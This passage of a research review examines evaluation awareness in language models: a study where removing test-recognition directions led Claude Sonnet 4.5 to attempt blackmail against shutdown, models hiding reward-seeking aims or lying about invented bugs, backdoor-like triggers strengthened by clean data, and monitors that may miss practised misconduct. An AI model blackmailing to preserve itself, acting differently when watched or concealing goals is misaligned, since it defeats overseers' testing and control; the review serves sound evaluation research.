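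The intact runs allow a rough check on the role of recognition. In 29 per cent of them, about 52 runs, the model did not say that it was in a test, and it did not attempt blackmail in any of these either. If it attempted blackmail at a rate of 7.2 per cent, 52 runs would contain no attempts only about 2 per cent of the time. Either the model recognised the test without saying so in many of those runs, or removing the directions did more than remove recognition.

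All these calculations treat the runs as independent, although they come from six versions of one scenario. They estimate how often the model attempts blackmail in those versions, and it may do so much more or less often in other conflicts.

### Suppression, belief or damage

One explanation is that recognising the test suppresses an active tendency towards blackmail. The lens showed the first part of the word "blackmail" in the intact model, so recognition had not removed the idea. But a model could represent blackmail simply because it understands what the emails make possible. To show suppression, an experiment would have to find the activity that leads to a blackmail attempt and show that it rises when recognition falls, whereas this one measured only what the model wrote.

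Another explanation is that the model's policy depends on what it believes. A person who takes a fire alarm for a drill walks out calmly, without having to suppress an urge to run. The model's written reasoning fits this account. In the intact runs, it typically began by calling the situation "clearly a test of my ethics". In the altered runs, it treated the shutdown as real and occasionally concluded that blackmail was its only option. A single decision process would give different results when its input changed, so signals need not compete.

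The intervention could also have damaged the model's judgement. A good control would remove an equally large set of unrelated directions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues used such controls in other experiments, including one where the model had to avoid naming France, but here they compared the altered model only with the intact one.

Some of the 28 directions may have other functions. The lens showed "fake" just as a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, planted an invented bug in some software. Removing the "fake" direction could therefore weaken a model's awareness of its own dishonesty as well as its awareness of being tested.

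Removing many lens directions can make a model behave worse on one test but not on another. Removing 176 directions related to ethics and reflection from Claude Haiku 4.5 left its score on a test of dishonesty at 0.25. On a different test, removing 63 such directions raised its deception score from 0.38 to 0.48.

In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of damage in open reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They looked for neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mention a test and the rest of the same reasoning. Before the intervention, stated awareness ranged from 12.6 to 51.8 per cent, depending on the model and benchmark. Fixing 5,000 of these neurons at their average activity outside the sentences that mention a test cut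 it to at most 1.4 per cent. Refusals of harmful requests also fell in QwQ-32B, the model they studied most closely.

Little of that fall in refusals happened because QwQ-32B stopped mentioning tests. Holding 30,000 neurons fixed lowered refusals from 56.5 to 46.4 per cent even on questions where the model mentioned no test before or after the change. Holding randomly chosen neurons in the same layers fixed lowered them only to 54.5 per cent.

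Feng and colleagues found that many of the selected neurons also write along directions that produce refusals. They therefore repeated the intervention while preserving that part of each layer's output. If Δ is the change that the intervention makes to a layer's output and r is the refusal direction, with length 1, the corrected change is:

Δ − (Δ · r) r

This correction restored about half of the lost refusals, while the model still rarely mentioned tests.

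| Possible cause of the fall in refusals | Share of the fall |
|---|---|
| Missing statements about tests | 4–10% |
| Weaker writing along the refusal direction | 48–57% |
| Unspoken awareness and other internal changes | 39–47% |

The share for missing statements isn't clearly different from zero. The share for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because it may not all be damage. If the neurons become active when the model recognises a test, their push towards refusal is one way that recognition makes the model safer. But a tester who overrides the neurons also weakens refusal directly, and could overestimate how often the model would misbehave if it merely failed to notice a test. The blackmail experiment had no equivalent correction, so weakened refusal may have caused some of its 13 attempts.

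### Other ways to change test awareness

Changing what a model believes without editing its activations avoids the problem of damage. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values bias their answers. In one experiment, the researchers added a sentence to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. Almost all the models then mentioned evaluation more often and showed less bias. This is good evidence that the models' behaviour depends on whether they believe they are being evaluated, although the sentence may also work as a hint to be careful.

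Steering studies give less consistent results. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, describes an earlier Anthropic experiment in which steering Sonnet 4.5 against features for fake or suspicious content made it mention tests less and misbehave more. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered several open models towards and away from test awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the effects on safety-related behaviour varied in size and direction.

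In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing test awareness did not increase self-preservation in either of the two models tested. Increasing awareness lowered the self-preservation rate in one of them, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent. Words that indicate awareness appeared in only 0.8 per cent of that model's normal responses, so there may have been little awareness to suppress. The result is compatible with a policy that depends on whether the model believes it is being tested, but it doesn't support the idea that test awareness was hiding much self-preservation in this model.

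The effect may also depend on what kind of test the model thinks it is facing. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B on potentially harmful requests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it took a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it took the request as a test of its boundaries. Removing "test awareness" as a single quantity would mix these opposite effects.

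Given these results and Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning, the best explanation for most of the blackmail result is a policy that depends on whether the model believes it is being tested. Damage may also have contributed, but how much is unknown. There is no direct evidence that test recognition and blackmail inhibit each other.

### Telling a model not to think of something

People who try not to think of a white bear often think of it more. Researchers have looked for the same effect in language models, where an instruction to avoid a concept must usually name it.

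In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models prompts that named a topic and then told the model not to mention a certain word. They added up to 1,024 tokens of filler text before measuring the word's probability. In most models, the forbidden word was more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest filler. The effect was strongest when the filler was related to the topic and weakest when it repeated earlier material. GPT-OSS-20B was an exception, with little rebound or even a reduction in the word's probability.

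The rebound could be ordinary repetition rather than an effect of the prohibition, because the comparison prompts left out the whole instruction, including its mention of the word. A better comparison would mention the word without forbidding it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that merely mentioning a concept to Claude could make it almost as prominent in the lens as telling the model to concentrate on it.

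Mann and colleagues also disabled individual attention heads and measured how the forbidden word's probability changed. About 27 per cent of the heads made the word more likely and 30 per cent made it less likely. A group of 15 to 20 heads typically accounted for at least 80 per cent of the rebound. This pattern fits an output contest, but disabling heads one at a time can't show whether one group also inhibits the other.

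A model can obey such an instruction and still represent the forbidden concept. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) discarded every answer that named the concept, then used probes to look for it in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the probes' scores, which ranged from 0 to 1, with those on matched prompts without the concept.

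| Activations the probe read | Largest increase in score | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 0.28 | 3 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.63 | 1 |

The average includes the tokens that name the concept, so it is unsurprising to find the concept in the first layer. The last token better indicates what the model is about to do, and at that token the difference shrank in later layers. The instruction therefore seems to weaken the concept where the model prepares its answer, but not elsewhere in the text. The increase also appeared when the prompt forbade the concept by describing it instead of naming it.

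Some attention heads may help the model comply. On average, heads attended to the concept's words slightly less when the prompt forbade the concept than when it invited the model to discuss it, but one head in layer 14 attended to them considerably more. Ramnauth and Scassellati also found that when the prompt forbade a concept, the model's answers stayed closer in meaning to it than answers to prompts that never involved it. For example, a description of a kitchen that avoids the word "knife" might still mention chopping.

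Claude shows a similar pattern. When the researchers told it to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared in the lens less often than when they told it to concentrate on the concept, but more often than when they gave neither instruction. When they told it more bluntly not to think about a concept, words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93 per cent of trials, compared with 17 per cent for the model before it was trained as an assistant. These words never appeared when they told it to think about the concept.

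A monitor can therefore still detect suppressed content, as expected when a behaviour loses only at the output. But the model needed its representation of France to avoid saying "France", so detecting "blackmail" doesn't by itself show whether the model is planning blackmail, avoiding it or reading about it.

### Behaviours that training hides

Training can make a model behave better while leaving the old behaviour available. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task and trained it to write short ethical reflections, but didn't train it on how to continue the tasks. They then placed it in situations where an agent had invented a software bug, and asked it for a progress report. They scored the report from 0 for admitting the invention to 1 for presenting the bug as real.

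| Model | Dishonesty score | Score after removing 176 ethics-related directions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.22 |

The training reduced dishonesty but didn't erase the tendency, since removing the added concepts brought most of the dishonesty back. General damage is unlikely to explain this return, because the original model's score didn't change. This is a clearer case of masking than the blackmail experiment, though it doesn't show whether the ethical concepts inhibited dishonesty or supplied reasons that led to a different decision.

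Signs of harmful training can also appear on prompts where the model behaves normally. The same researchers examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become more broadly misaligned. They asked it for ordinary functions, such as one that checks credit-card numbers, and began its response with "I". The lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick", which were almost absent in a model without the harmful training. These words already appeared after the model had read documents describing the cheats, before it had practised any. Later safety training reduced the signal but did not eliminate it. On prompts unrelated to coding, the lens showed no sign of the problem.

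Another model had learned to seek high scores from the biased scoring system used in its training and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its lens even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in the comparison model's lens, and the logit lens did not show them in the model with the hidden aim. In both studies, the researchers knew what the training had added, which made it much easier to choose the words to look for.

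Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed a method that doesn't need this knowledge. They ran a model on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. They subtracted the old activations from the new ones at the first five tokens and averaged the differences. Translating the average into words, or steering the model with it, often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model that had picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers, the results included "cat" and "kitty".

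Researchers tested 33 specially trained models built on seven base models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent with access to the traces left by this training identified its general purpose more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and identified specific details over 30 times better. But the traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data, so the method works best on narrow training that no one has tried to hide. It also needs the original model for comparison.

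Adding ordinary data can activate a hidden behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. They then trained fresh copies of the model either on these lists alone or on a mix of these and lists written for other users without the German instruction.

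| Training data | German answers when the prompt mentions Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 lists for Michael | 0% |
| The same lists and 100,000 clean lists | 72% |

The model never answered in German when the prompt mentioned another name or no name. Longer training didn't explain the difference, because training on Michael's lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model that prefers small weights. Suppose the number task has an input strength of 3 and the name a strength of 1, with weights a and b. The lists for Michael require:

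3a + b = 1

The smallest weights that satisfy this are a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, so in an ordinary conversation the name produces only a tenth of the trait. The clean lists contain the task without the trait, which requires 3a = 0. The weights therefore become a = 0 and b = 1, and the name produces the whole trait by itself.

The effect also occurs with misconduct. When Clarke and colleagues trained a model only on examples of cheating on tasks, it gave misaligned responses 6.7 per cent of the time under a prompt that asked for such behaviour, about the same as before training. When they mixed the cheating examples with clean ones, which made up 80 per cent of the data, the rate under that prompt rose to 15.7 per cent, while the rate under a normal prompt stayed the same. Someone who tested the cheating examples separately would have judged them almost harmless.

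Clean data has the opposite effect if it includes the trigger. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) replaced some of the responses under a triggering prompt with clean ones and found that the unwanted trait became weaker under that prompt in every setup. In the regression model, these examples are evidence that the trigger doesn't always lead to the trait. A developer who knows the trigger can use this as a defence, but adding clean data without knowing the trigger could make the trait stronger when the trigger appears.

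A hidden trigger of this kind is a condition that must be met before the behaviour occurs. While the trigger is absent, there may be no competing behaviour for a monitor to detect, and removing the model's awareness that it is being tested won't necessarily reveal anything.

### What evaluators can do

A model's written responses are a poor measure of whether it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six open models they studied. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness, and the probe scores were hardly better than random directions at predicting which responses showed awareness.

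Training a model to stop mentioning tests could therefore make the problem less visible without solving it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to write code differently in tests and in real use. They resampled the models' reasoning until it did not mention testing. The difference in behaviour remained, at 7 per cent in one model and 65 per cent in another.

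Internal measurements can help, within limits. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues built a score that compares the prominence of "fictional" and "simulation" in the lens with that of 100 unrelated words. On transcripts from Opus 4.6, it agreed fairly well with a separate method that translates activations into text, with an AUROC of 0.85. But the other method flagged only 198 of about 94,000 positions. A threshold that caught three quarters of these might also flag a fifth of the rest, giving about 150 correct alarms and nearly 19,000 false ones. The score is therefore more useful for comparing whole sets of tests than for judging single positions.

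Evaluators can use such comparisons to make tests more realistic. Rewriting prompts to resemble real use lowered the score on all 11 sets of tests, and the drop was statistically clear on eight. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that the plausibility of the task mattered more than the realism of the scenario. Better prompts reduce recognition but don't eliminate it, so evaluators still need to report the number of clean runs alongside the share in which the model noticed the test. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

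Where recognition remains common, evaluators can remove it from the model's activations and look for changes in behaviour. They should compare the result with an equally large removal of unrelated concepts, then repeat the experiment while preserving the refusal direction. Varying the strength of the removal in small steps would show whether misconduct appears before the model's other abilities begin to fail. If changing the prompt and changing the activations lead to similar behaviour, damage to the model is a less likely explanation.

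To find behaviours that appear only under certain conditions, evaluators need to vary names, system prompts, languages and tasks. Where possible, they should also compare the model with its earlier versions and test the full training mixture instead of inspecting each dataset separately. They may still miss a rare trigger.

Monitoring the J-space, the small part of the activations that the Jacobian lens can describe with a few words, could also fail because, as Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues warn, "a sufficiently practiced misaligned behavior" might not pass through it. For example, Claude can end a line of text at the right length without the number of characters appearing in the lens. If a model had practised a harmful act until it became equally automatic, reading the J-space or removing concepts from it might give no warning.
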